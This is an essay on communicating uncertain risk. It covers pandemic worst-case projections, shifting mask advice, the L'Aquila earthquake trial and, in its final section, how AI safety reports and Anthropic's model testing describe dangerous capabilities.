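| Assumed | 30% of people fall ill and 0.35% of them die | Cases keep doubling about every 20 days, with no further action or change in behaviour | No control measures or change in behaviour, and 0.9% of infected people die |
| Published | Up to 65,000 deaths | 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million with unreported cases | 510,000 deaths |
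| Reported | "Up to" 65,000, but "at least" 63,000 in one early version | "1.4 million cases predicted" | Often quoted with 2.2 million deaths for the United States, from the same study |
| Happened | 457 known deaths | About 28,600 reported cases in the whole West African epidemic | Lockdown from 23 March 2020, and more than 235,000 UK deaths by the end of 2023 |

The swine flu figure came from a briefing on 16 July 2009 by Liam Donaldson, England's chief medical officer. That evening the BBC's medical correspondent, Walsh (2009), in *Time for concern, not panic*, set out all six of the death tolls behind it:

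| Share of ill people who die | 5% fall ill | 10% fall ill | 30% fall ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,100 | 6,200 | 19,000 |
| 0.35% | 11,000 | 22,000 | 65,000 |

Walsh wrote that headline writers would be sure to choose the largest figure, and that most people would probably remember it. The Independent's headline, *NHS prepares for 65,000 deaths from swine flu*, used it, though the article explained that it was not a prediction. The Times at first presented a maximum as a minimum, reporting that "at least" 63,000 people would die, then changed the words to "up to", according to Avian Flu Diary (2009), a blog that tracked the coverage.

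Donaldson had taken great care to say that the figures were for planning, and Hine found that a number of journalists reported them responsibly, but the impression still spread that the government was "predicting" 65,000 deaths. She attributed this to planning assumptions being the only description the government had published of how the pandemic might develop. Walsh's table contains smaller numbers, but none has a likelihood beside it, so a reader couldn't tell whether 3,100 or 65,000 was closer to what the experts expected. After the first wave, modellers made very accurate forecasts of the second, but the government never used them in public.

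The UK government lowered the worst case twice. In September, according to HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, it cut the assumed fatality rate to 0.1%, which brought the total number of deaths down to the 19,000 in Walsh's table. Its *Swine Flu Guidance for Planners* (2009), issued on 22 October, reduced the assumed illness rate to 12% and allowed for no more than 1,000 further deaths.

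When Hine's review came out, The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* reported that the warnings of 65,000 deaths had "proved far too pessimistic". A worst case should nearly always be higher than the outcome, so this is a poor criticism of one. It is a better criticism of the whole table, because even the smallest of the six figures was almost seven times the number of known deaths. According to Hine's review, the figures were too high because many infected people had no symptoms and were never counted, and many others were already immune. All six scenarios shared the same errors, even though their range looked wide.

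The Ebola figure came from a US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) paper, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014), which compared what would happen with and without a larger response. If trends continued, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015. The researchers thought that only about two in five cases were being reported, so they raised the figure to 1.4 million. If by late December 70% of patients were instead in treatment units or other places where they were unlikely to infect others, the epidemic would almost have ended by 20 January. Each 30-day delay in expanding treatment would roughly triple peak daily cases.

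CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2014) put the condition, "Without additional interventions or changes in community behavior", before the number. International Business Times' *Ebola Virus Outbreak 2014* (2014) had the headline "1.4 Million Cases Predicted By January, CDC Says", although the article also gave the hopeful scenario. *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015* (Sheridan, 2014) reported that cases could range from 550,000 to 1.4 million. Readers could easily have taken 550,000 as the best outcome, but both ends of that range assumed no additional interventions or changes in behavior.

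Meltzer and his co-authors also projected cases to 20 January, almost five months after their last data, although they wrote that it might be more appropriate to limit the model to periods such as three months. Over those five months, cases would multiply about 150-fold if they doubled every 20 days, but only 56-fold if they doubled every 25 days.

The COVID-19 figure had the plainest warning of the three. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Report 9*, an Imperial College London study, with the words "In the (unlikely) absence of any control measures". They thought people were highly likely to change their behaviour even without government orders. The 510,000 deaths were a baseline for comparing policies. The best policy that only slowed the virus would halve the deaths, but patients would still need about eight times as many intensive care beds as hospitals could provide,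 so they recommended trying to reverse the epidemic's growth instead.

They published the total without a range, although they gave a range of 0.4% to 1.4% for the fatality rate. Scaling the deaths by those rates gives roughly 230,000 to 790,000. Another group's projection for England alone, in evidence released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), gave a central figure of 570,000 deaths and a range of 150,000 to 1.2 million.

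Readers can quote a worst case with its condition and still misuse it as a benchmark, because almost any response looks successful compared with no response. On 29 March 2020, President Donald Trump cited the estimate of 2.2 million US deaths if the country did nothing, and said that holding deaths to between 100,000 and 200,000 would be "a very good job".

### Checking a projection after people have acted

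Imperial's projection has the same problem as the forecast of New York's hospital beds. Because Britain introduced control measures, the 235,000 UK deaths that followed can't show how many people an uncontrolled epidemic would have killed. It would therefore be wrong to call the projection a failure because fewer people died, or to subtract the actual deaths from the projected ones and conclude that lockdown saved 275,000 lives.

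The assumptions can be checked, though. Imperial's figure of 2.2 million US deaths implies that about 0.8% of infected people would die. That is near the bottom of the range from the later antibody surveys for April 2020, so the assumption was reasonable and perhaps a little low. Neil Ferguson, who led the study, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that infections had been doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March, which was within the range his team had explored. An independent check of the doubling time would be better.

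Near-term predictions also test the model, because people have had less time to respond. The CDC team predicted 2,618 reported cases in Liberia by 9 September, 9% more than the actual count of 2,407. The prediction for Sierra Leone on 13 September was 7% too low. These are good results, but they cover only 11 and 16 days. If the Liberian error had kept compounding at the same rate until January, the prediction would have reached three times the actual count.

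The actual error was far larger. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) reports that by 27 December Liberia had 8,012 cases, compared with the 226,000 projected without further action. Sierra Leone had 9,409, compared with 7,600.

The Sierra Leone result is more revealing because action should push cases below a no-action projection. The real number was above it, so something in the projection must have been wrong. Better reporting may explain part of the gap. CDC had lowered its correction for missed cases from 2.5 to 2, which by itself would raise 7,600 reported cases to 9,500. But if that were the whole explanation, the extra treatment beds would have had almost no effect, so the disease was probably also spreading faster than the model assumed.

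In Liberia, the response explains some of the gap. In *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response*, Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues cite an estimate that treatment units, community care and safe burials prevented about 9,100 cases between 23 September and the end of October, and each of those people could have infected others. They also say that the projections helped persuade governments to send aid, which reached about $2.2 billion by March 2015. But Liberia's weekly cases had peaked in mid-September, before the CDC published its figures on the 23rd, so their publication can't have started the decline.

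People in Liberia had already been changing their behaviour. *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County* describes a model of one Liberian county that included the new treatment beds but no change in behaviour. Half of its simulations had at least 13,411 cases by 1 November, far more than occurred. A version with growing public awareness fitted the real epidemic closely, though a close fit is easier to achieve when the modeller already knows the outcome.

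The model's assumption of exponential growth was also doubtful. Chowell, Viboud and colleagues (2017) found in *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* that local outbreaks mostly grew more slowly than an exponential curve. This was true even in the Guinean district where the epidemic probably began, before any large-scale control measures. Ebola spreads mainly within households and at funerals, so it quickly runs out of people to infect nearby. Chowell and colleagues recommend treating any early projection beyond a few weeks as a scenario.

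They also think the dire estimates probably catalyzed a strong international response. That was a benefit, but it doesn't show that the estimates were accurate, and an agency can't count on it every time. Relias Media's *CDC bases infection projections on modeling* notes that the overestimates led some people to suspect that officials had raised fear to win support. CDC's January update was harder to attack in this way because it gave a baseline for each country and showed how the total would change if isolation of patients became slightly better or worse. For Sierra Leone in March 2015, the baseline was 15,700 reported cases, with bounds of 13,500 and 20,100.

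The same limits apply to claims about what an earlier response would have achieved. Heather Hallett, who chairs the Covid-19 Inquiry, said that locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports that two academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, objected that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as historical fact. They are right that nobody can observe what would have happened under an earlier lockdown, and the figure should have come with its assumptions. But the estimate isn't excessive, because at Ferguson's doubling times there would have been about a third as many infections a week earlier.

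### The danger of planning for one scenario

A single worst case is easy to budget for, but planning only for it can leave a country unready for anything else. *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a 2021 report by a House of Lords committee on risk planning, urged the government to build more general preparedness instead of trying to forecast and mitigate separate risks. The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, found that the UK had relied too much on one scenario, an influenza pandemic, and had planned to cope with the disease's effects instead of preventing its spread. It recommended replacing single reasonable worst cases with a wider range of scenarios that include prevention.

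The influenza planners, for example, took the number of illnesses as given and asked how many hospital beds and graves the country would need. A figure of 750,000 deaths gives readers no reason to ask whether testing and quarantine could reduce the number.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* found that all four UK governments knew in early 2020 that up to 80% of the population could be infected in the reasonable worst case, and still did not act with enough urgency. The label may have contributed, because a minister who heard "worst case" could reasonably have thought that outcome was unlikely. In Imperial's model, 81% of people caught the virus if nobody did anything, so the "worst case" for infections was close to the central estimate for an uncontrolled epidemic. Ministers may have made the opposite mistake to the one in 2009, when people took an unlikely scenario for a forecast,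 and the results were much worse.

Hine recommended that ministers decide early in a pandemic whether to prepare for the worst case or the most likely outcome, while watching events and changing course when necessary. They can only make that choice if their advisers give them estimates of both.

### What false alarms cost

Swine flu cost the UK about £1.2 billion, though more than half of that went on preparations, such as drug stockpiles, that would also have been useful in a worse pandemic. Officials often worry more that people will ignore the next warning, an effect that is harder to measure.

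The best evidence comes from US tornado warnings, about three in four of which are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12–29% higher and expected injuries 14–32% higher, after allowing for other differences. This is a large effect, but the study measured casualties and could not show whether people had ignored warnings.

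A survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, reported in *Cry wolf effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), casts some doubt on that explanation. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took shelter, and residents had little idea what that share was. Those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to protect themselves. People may not act as they say they do in a survey, so the casualty data deserve more weight. But the effect of false alarms is evidently more complicated than people learning to ignore warnings.

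In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested how false alarms affect people's decisions. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer. Both very high and very low rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, and slightly reducing false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of freezing improved decisions and made participants more willing to follow the advice. People who are told there is a 30% chance of ice have less reason to feel deceived if the road stays dry.

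These participants made many small decisions and saw each result immediately, while a country may go ten years between pandemics. The experiment supports giving a probability with a worst case, but it can't show how much trust that would preserve.

A probability also lets an official explain why most alarms should be false. In the earlier example, closing schools was worthwhile if the chance of a severe epidemic was above 1%. An official who always closed them at just over 1% would do so unnecessarily about 99 times for each time it was needed, and each closure would still have been the right decision. This is much easier to explain before the first closure than after several have proved unnecessary.

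### A worst case rewritten

When a worst case depends mainly on whether people act, the statement should give both the result of acting and the result of doing nothing. The CDC could have put its figures in one sentence: "If nothing more is done, there could be 1.4 million Ebola cases by 20 January, but if 70% of patients are safely isolated by late December, the epidemic will be almost over by then."

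The swine flu figure needed a likelihood and a central estimate. The government published neither, so this version borrows them from the invented example of two independent rates:

"Hospitals and mortuaries should prepare for up to 65,000 swine flu deaths by the end of winter, but we think there is only about a 1 in 30 chance of so many, and our best estimate is about 6,000. Deaths could reach 65,000 if 30% of people fall ill and 1 in 300 of them die."

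An editor could shorten that sentence to "NHS plans for 65,000 flu deaths but expects 6,000" and still be accurate. The best estimate of 6,000 would have been more than ten times too high, and critics would have been right to say so, because unlike the 65,000, it was meant as a forecast. If the modellers had no basis for the 1 in 30, they could have said they were unable to estimate the chance and kept the rest of the sentence.

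The same information would also fit on a chart with three bars, each labelled with its chance and its use:

| Deaths by the end of winter | Chance of at least this many | What the figure is for |
|---|---|---|
| 6,200 (best estimate) | 1 in 2 | Advice to the public and normal winter staffing |
| 19,000 | 1 in 5 | Extra staff on standby |
| 65,000 (worst case for planning) | 1 in 30 | Emergency hospital and mortuary space |

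## Giving and changing advice before the evidence arrives

Hospitals can plan around a worst case, but most people want to know what to do now. Officials often have to advise them before anyone has done the relevant study, and some of that advice will turn out to be wrong. How much harm this does depends partly on how officials first worded the advice.

### Three meanings of "no evidence"

On 12 January 2020, when laboratories had confirmed 41 cases of a new coronavirus in Wuhan, the WHO's *COVID-19* (2020) reported "no clear evidence of human to human transmission". Two days later, the WHO tweeted that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found no clear evidence of it.

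On the day of the tweet, the WHO's technical lead, Maria Van Kerkhove, told reporters that there may already have been limited spread between people, mainly within families. She added that this would not be surprising given SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, according to a timeline by the WHO (2020). Business Insider, citing the Guardian, reports that a middle-ranking official asked for the tweet to balance her briefing, which seemed to conflict with the Chinese findings. Nine days later, the WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) confirmed that people were infecting each other and gave a preliminary estimate that each case led to 1.4 to 2.5 more.

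The tweet may have been accurate, but it gave almost the opposite impression from the briefing. In his 2021 Astral Codex Ten post *The Phrase "No Evidence" Is A Red Flag For Bad Science Communication*, Scott Alexander pointed out that scientists and journalists use "no evidence" both for claims that are quite likely but unchecked and for claims they are confident are false. It helps to divide the unchecked claims further, into those nobody has studied and those studied too weakly to tell whether they are true.

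| What "no evidence" means | Example | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has studied it | Parachutes prevent injuries | "Nobody has run a trial, but parachutes obviously work." |
| The studies are too weak to tell | The new virus spreads between people (mid-January 2020) | "It may be spreading between people. We have not investigated enough cases to know." |
| Good studies suggest it is false | Vaccines cause miscarriages | "Researchers have looked for this and are confident that vaccines do not cause miscarriages." |

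Alexander worried mainly about trust. Someone who read that there was "no evidence" of human-to-human spread, and then saw a pandemic, has little reason to feel reassured on reading that there is "no evidence" that vaccines killed 45,000 people. He suggested writing "no evidence either way" when nobody has investigated a question.

When people look for something and don't find it, how much they should change their minds depends on how likely it was beforehand and how hard they looked. Suppose that, after SARS and MERS, an expert thought there was a 70% chance that the new virus could spread between people. If an early investigation would miss such spread half the time, finding none should lower the expert's estimate only to 54%. If the investigation would miss it just one time in 20, the estimate should fall to 10%.

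A newspaper reported that a study had found "no evidence" that a new COVID-19 variant was less lethal than earlier ones. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that the variant was less lethal fell from 72% to 63%, then rose to 80%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Addendum To "No Evidence" Post*. The forecasters treated the result as weak evidence against lower lethality, while many readers of the headline would have thought it settled the question.

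A health agency may reasonably hesitate to announce a 70% chance based mostly on experience with other viruses. But Van Kerkhove conveyed the same concern without a number by saying what might be happening and why it would not be surprising.

### The change in advice on face masks

On 29 February 2020, the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were not effective in protecting the general public, and that a shortage would put health workers and their communities at risk. At the time, the CDC recommended masks only for people who were ill and those caring for them.

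Adams was open about the shortage, but he did not mention how weak the evidence was. Trials of masks outside hospitals had mostly concerned flu, and many participants had not worn their masks as instructed, so the lack of a clear benefit was weak evidence that masks didn't work. "Not effective" meant "not shown to be effective". Adams also did not explain why masks would protect nurses but nobody else. Alexander noted that people had a sensible reason to expect some benefit, since blocking droplets from the mouth should slow the disease if droplets spread it.

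On 3 April, the CDC recommended that everyone wear cloth face coverings in public places where it was hard to keep apart. It cited growing evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus, and asked the public to leave medical masks for health workers. Some of the relevant evidence was already six weeks old. About half the infected people on the Diamond Princess had felt well when tested, though this didn't show that they could infect others. Anthony Fauci later said that concern about mask shortages was one reason for the earlier advice.

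The February message could have given the two reasons separately: "Masks may help a little, but the trials are too weak to tell. Hospitals are running short, so please leave medical masks for them." Officials could then have recommended cloth masks in April without contradicting themselves. Some people would probably still have bought medical masks after hearing that they might help, and officials had to weigh that risk against the loss of trust if people later felt misled.

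Studies of social media give some idea of that loss. *COVID-19 and Masking Disparities* examined posts on the CDC's Facebook page and found that 74 of them, or 7%, expressed fury that the agency had apparently contradicted itself. Some of the anger came from people who had already thought masks were necessary. One person had started wearing a mask because the government's early advice seemed suspicious. *Evolving Face Mask Guidance During a Pandemic* found that the share of tweets about masks that were negative rose after the April recommendation, while words associated with trust became less common.

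But people who post about masks are not typical of the public, and an angry post doesn't show that its writer will ignore the next announcement. *Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased* reports a survey of 2,035 people in which 33% said their trust in scientists had grown during the pandemic and only 7% said it had fallen. The survey covered everything scientists did, including developing vaccines, so it can't isolate the effect of the reversal on masks. The reversal clearly angered some people, but a general collapse of trust in scientists seems unlikely.

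### L'Aquila: a low probability becomes a reassurance

In early 2009, small earthquakes kept shaking L'Aquila, a medieval city in central Italy. *At Fault?* (Hall, 2011) reports prosecutors' counts of 69 tremors in January, 78 in February and 100 in March. A laboratory technician, Giampaolo Giuliani, alarmed residents by predicting earthquakes from radon gas levels, a method scientists do not accept. A stronger shock, of magnitude 4.1, struck on 30 March.

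Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, called a meeting of expert advisers in the city for the next day. In a recorded phone call, he described it as more of a "media operation" to reassure the public, according to *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, 2013).

The scientists spoke cautiously at the meeting. Enzo Boschi, a geophysicist, said a repeat of the city's devastating 1703 earthquake was unlikely in the short term but nobody could totally exclude it. The group concluded that there was no reason to regard a series of small tremors as "a sure predictor" of a strong earthquake. That was true, but people also needed to know whether the tremors raised the chance of one.

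Bertolaso's deputy, the hydraulic engineer Bernardo De Bernardinis, went much further in public. In an interview before the meeting, he said scientists had told him there was "no danger", and that the tremors were favourable because they were discharging energy. Most seismologists reject that idea. When a journalist suggested everyone should have a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a local red.

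Late on 5 April, another strong tremor shook the city. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, had grown up in a family that left the house after every shock and slept in the car. This time he remembered the official assurances and persuaded his wife and daughter to stay in their flat. At 3:32 a.m., a magnitude 6.3 earthquake destroyed the building and killed them both. The earthquake killed 309 people in total.

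A study of three other Italian areas had found that about 2% of medium-sized shocks in swarms were followed by a major earthquake within several days. Its author thought the figure probably applied around L'Aquila too. Jordan, a seismologist who chaired an international review for the Italian government, estimated that the tremors had raised the risk by perhaps 100 times. If both figures were about right, the chance of a major earthquake had risen from roughly 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50, though one was still unlikely.

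"Unlikely" describes only the first half of that, and listeners often take it to mean a smaller chance than it does. The writer David Wolman, quoted in AFP's *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case* (2014), observed that a scientist who hears "improbable" remembers that rare events do occur, while other people hear "it ain't gonna happen". De Bernardinis went further than "unlikely" and said there was no danger.

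A lawyer for one of the scientists compared their advice to recommending air travel because it is statistically the safest way to travel. The recommendation would still be right even if the plane crashed. The comparison is a fair defence of stating a low probability, but it does little to justify the reassurance, because a traveller has to choose some form of transport, whereas people in L'Aquila could sleep outside, an easy precaution that many of them already took. At a 2% chance, sleeping outside would be unnecessary about 49 times in 50, and many families would still think it worthwhile.

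### What the courts decided

In October 2012, a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each of them to six years in prison. Scotti explains in *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* that the judge convicted them for assessing the risk poorly and giving the public incomplete and unclear information. Many scientists believed that he had punished the defendants for failing to predict the earthquake, but he accepted that prediction was impossible. He reasoned that this also made it impossible to predict that no earthquake would occur.

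An appeals court cleared the six scientists in November 2014 and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. According to The Scientist's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter*, the court found a proven link only between his words and victims' decisions. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later (Cartlidge 2015, *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good*). A prosecutor had objected that none of the experts at the meeting disputed the idea that small tremors release dangerous energy.

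The American seismologist Lucy Jones thought the appeal verdict was appropriate but did not think it vindicated the way seismologists worked. She said in Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* that scientists need to take responsibility for how others communicate their information. The advisers in L'Aquila issued no written statement after the meeting, and nobody prepared the minutes until after the earthquake, so reporters had little to check De Bernardinis's claims against.

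Jordan thought Giuliani's predictions had trapped the authorities into answering a yes-or-no question about whether a larger earthquake was coming. They could instead have said:

"A strong earthquake this week is unlikely, but the chance may be about 1 in 50, which is far higher than usual. If you normally sleep outside after a tremor, keep doing so. We will publish a new estimate tomorrow."

### The provisional statement

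In its *Outbreak communication guidelines* (2005), the WHO advised officials to announce an outbreak early, acknowledge that the first information may change, avoid excessive reassurance and tell people how to protect themselves. It did not consider a small number of cases or a lack of information sufficient reason to wait.

The US guidance is similar. CDC's *CERC in an Infectious Disease Outbreak* tells officials to state what they know, what they don't know and what they are doing to find out. CDC's *Message Template for the First Minutes of All Emergencies* ends with the time of the next update and how people will receive it. Together, these make a five-part statement, and researchers have tested some parts much better than others.

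| Part of the statement | Evidence for including it |
|---|---|
| What is known | Experiments show that adding a range to a number costs little or no trust |
| What is not known | The WHO's 2017 review found moderate-quality evidence for saying this explicitly, though vague caveats can reduce trust |
| What officials are doing to find out | Mostly expert opinion and experience |
| What to do meanwhile | In one randomised trial, adding a recommendation to a finding did not change trust |
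| When the next update comes | Mostly expert opinion and experience |

The review in the table is part of the WHO's *Communicating risk in public health emergencies* (2017), which acknowledged that the organisation's earlier manuals had relied on expert opinion and lessons from past disasters. The guidance gave a "strong" recommendation to disclose uncertainty. That label does not describe the quality of the evidence, since the guidance made some strong recommendations on moderate or even low-quality evidence because experience suggested clear benefits.

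The randomised trial *Using Normative Language When Describing Scientific Findings* showed people social media posts about face masks. Some posts only described what masks do, and others also recommended wearing them. The researchers expected the recommendation to reduce trust in scientists, but it had no effect on trust. This is reassuring for officials who worry that giving advice will make them seem less objective. However, each person saw only one post, and the trial did not measure whether people followed the advice.

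People also face different risks, so a single instruction may not suit everyone. CDC's *Basic tenets of emergency risk communication* suggests offering a minimum response, a maximum response and a recommended one in between. In L'Aquila, the minimum might have been to check the way out, the maximum to spend the night outside, and the recommended response to sleep near the door.

### How to change the advice

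The Public Health Communications Collaborative's *CALM Approach to Uncertainty* (2024) recommends telling people that guidance may change as the facts do. This is better than nothing, but like "there is some uncertainty", it doesn't tell people what might change or why. Officials can be more specific by announcing which results would change the advice. Jordan's commission similarly recommended tying earthquake alert levels to probability thresholds that officials set in advance after weighing costs and benefits.

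Suppose the official closes schools on Wednesday and says:

"Two of the 40 people with confirmed infections have died. We do not know how many milder cases we are missing, so we are testing people at random. Schools will close from tomorrow, because our hospitals could run out of beds if more than 1 in 20 infected people need one. If Friday's results are clearly below 1 in 20, schools will reopen on Monday. If not, they will stay closed while we test more people. The next update is on Friday at 5 p.m."

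On Friday, the results are good:

"Schools will reopen on Monday. On Wednesday, we did not know whether more than 1 in 20 infected people would need a hospital bed. Random tests now suggest that the figure is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 30, allowing for recent infections. This assumes that the people who agreed to a test are typical of the district. Our limit is still 1 in 20, and we would close schools again if new results went above it. Wednesday's statement is still on our website, marked as out of date. The next results are due on Tuesday."

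The new figures also help explain why the official's two teams disagreed. If 1 in 50 infected people need hospital care, and 1 in 10 of those patients die, then about 1 in 500 infected people die in hospital. So the hospital team and the household survey team could both have been right about the people they counted.

After an official commits to a limit in advance, the results might come in an unexpected form, or a new variant might make the limit irrelevant. The official should therefore describe the limit as the main reason for a change and leave room for others. The word "clearly" also matters, because without it schools would close and reopen every few days if the estimate moved between 1 in 19 and 1 in 21. The WHO's 2017 review lists avoiding rapid changes in information among the practices associated with greater trust.

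Keeping the old statement online lets people check what officials said. The WHO left the April 2020 version of its COVID-19 timeline up, with a note that it had published an update on 29 June. Silently replacing a page makes an ordinary correction look like a cover-up if someone has saved a copy. The AI Futures Project went further and printed an old forecast beside the new one.

The official should also say whether the advice changed because of new data or because of a new judgment about how to act on the data. In the earlier example, closing schools was worthwhile if the chance of a severe epidemic was above 1%. If exams double the harm of closing, the threshold rises to 2%. At an estimated chance of 1.5%, the advice would change from closing to opening without any new medical evidence. The official could say, "The risk is the same as last week, but exams begin on Monday, and we now think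 closing schools would do more harm than good." Parents who disagreed would know that they were disagreeing about priorities.

People often have to make this distinction themselves. *Intervening on Trust in Science to Reduce Belief in COVID-19 Misinformation* points out that trusting the finding that masks reduce spread is different from trusting a recommendation that everyone wear one. Advice can also change mainly because the data changed. In June 2021, the CDC was advising that vaccinated people did not need masks in indoor public places, but by September it was again recommending masks for everyone. *Endorsements vs. information* attributes this to a surge in cases caused by the Delta variant.

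### Passing on an early estimate

Most people hear official advice from a journalist, a relative or a stranger online, who may drop the words that made it accurate. On 14 January 2020, the WHO tweeted that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found no *clear evidence* that the new coronavirus spread between people. About two months later, a Fox News headline shortened this to *WHO haunted by January tweet saying China found no human transmission*. The tweet deserved criticism, but leaving out "clear evidence" made a statement about weak evidence sound like a denial that the virus spread between people.

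Anyone who repeats an early estimate should include its date, source, range and any condition it depends on. Without the date, people may keep sharing a figure after officials have replaced it. The source lets readers look for a newer version and assess whoever produced the number. When the range is left out, usually only its most alarming end gets repeated. Readers can also mistake a planning scenario for a forecast if they aren't told the condition behind it.

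Journalists can also ask for missing information. In L'Aquila, the reporter who suggested a glass of wine to De Bernardinis could have asked him which scientist had told him there was no danger, and then called that scientist. The public broadcaster KQED similarly concluded from the case that journalists have to double-check scientific claims even when time is short.

All four details can fit in a short post: "On Friday, the health department estimated that 1 in 100 to 1 in 30 infected people need hospital care, assuming the people it tested are typical of the district." Someone who reads it three weeks later will at least know to look for a newer figure.

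## Reporting what AI systems might be able to do before harm is seen

The health official could count patients from the first day, but someone who has to say whether a new AI model could help a beginner make a biological weapon has no cases to count, and the first would be a disaster. Companies and researchers therefore test what a model can do, then infer from the results what harm it might enable. That inference is much less certain than the test results, and public statements often leave it out.

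### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce for governments. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

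In July 2026, a panel set up by the UN General Assembly used the same term but described only half of the problem. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that by the time policymakers have the evidence they need, it might be too late to act on it. It did not mention the danger of acting too early in that passage. At the launch, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). (The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the first report and co-chairs the UN panel, so their shared vocabulary is not a sign of independent agreement.)

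Demanding evidence before acting tends to cause delay, partly because AI companies control so much of the evidence. The UN panel points out that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the data companies choose to share. Bengio and colleagues add that a realistic study of whether AI helps people make weapons could break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. A government that insists on that kind of proof may not act until after an attack.

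But early rules can also do damage. Attackers and defenders use many of the same methods to find flaws in software, so a broad ban on AI help could leave defenders worse off. Something similar has already happened on a small scale in biology, where Anthropic's filters for its model Claude Fable 5 were stopping too much harmless work. In August 2026, the company loosened them, cutting the number of blocked biology requests by about 85%. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters still blocked virology and toxicology. A company can loosen its own filter quickly, but a law requiring the original filter would have taken much longer to change.

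The dilemma is therefore milder for rules that are easy to reverse, and milder still for rules that produce evidence. Requiring companies to publish their test results, like the official's week of random testing, costs little and makes the next decision easier.

### How the two reports separate findings from forecasts

Both reports combine things that have already happened with things that might.

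| | *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | UN panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks | Over a billion people use conversational AI every week |
| Extrapolated | Four scenarios for 2030, from stagnation to faster progress | If the length of software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will soon do work that takes programmers days or weeks |
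| Disputed | Some experts find it implausible that people could lose control of AI, while others think it could end in human extinction | US data show a fall in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, while Danish data show almost no effect |

Bengio and colleagues make the status of their claims fairly easy to see. Their chapters on risks have separate passages for recent changes and gaps in the evidence, and an asterisk marks references that come mainly from AI companies. In the chapter on biological weapons, much of the evidence about particular models has an asterisk. They also explain that experts disagree about losing control of AI because those experts expect different things of future models' abilities, behaviour and uses.

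The UN panel has a mandate to record both consensus and disagreement, and its members need not endorse every point. It properly words its forecast about programmers as a conditional projection, beginning with "if". It is less careful with the employment data, which it treats as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the US figure covers only workers aged 22 to 25, so the two studies may also have counted different groups of people.

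Neither summary puts its main risks on a fixed scale like the IPCC's. The UN panel writes that the gap between AI's abilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and a reader could take "may" to mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance. Experts are so divided that a single probability would have been hard to justify, but the panel could have described the range of their opinions.

Both reports also go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, and wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. By May 2026, METR's 80% time horizon had passed three hours. The UN panel's next annual report will inform a meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. At the panel's doubling rate, that leaves time for one and a half to two and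 a half more doublings. The panel plans shorter briefs between annual reports, which will help if it openly revises the old figures in them.

### What "we could not rule out" means

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models, including filters on requests about biological weapons. These safeguards were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic had no definitive evidence that Opus 4 could do this, but said it could not rule it out.

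Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes testing the model through probing by experts, questions on virology, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, and trials of how much the model helped people with the task of acquiring a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that, on stand-in tasks, the model helped people substantially more than the internet alone did. These results were some evidence of danger, but the exercises left out most of the work of making a weapon.

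If Anthropic had assumed that the model was safe until proven dangerous, it could truthfully have reported the same results as "no definitive evidence" that Opus 4 helps beginners make weapons. Instead, it required test evidence that the model was safe. Readers need to know which standard a company used, because they can learn little about the data from the wording alone.

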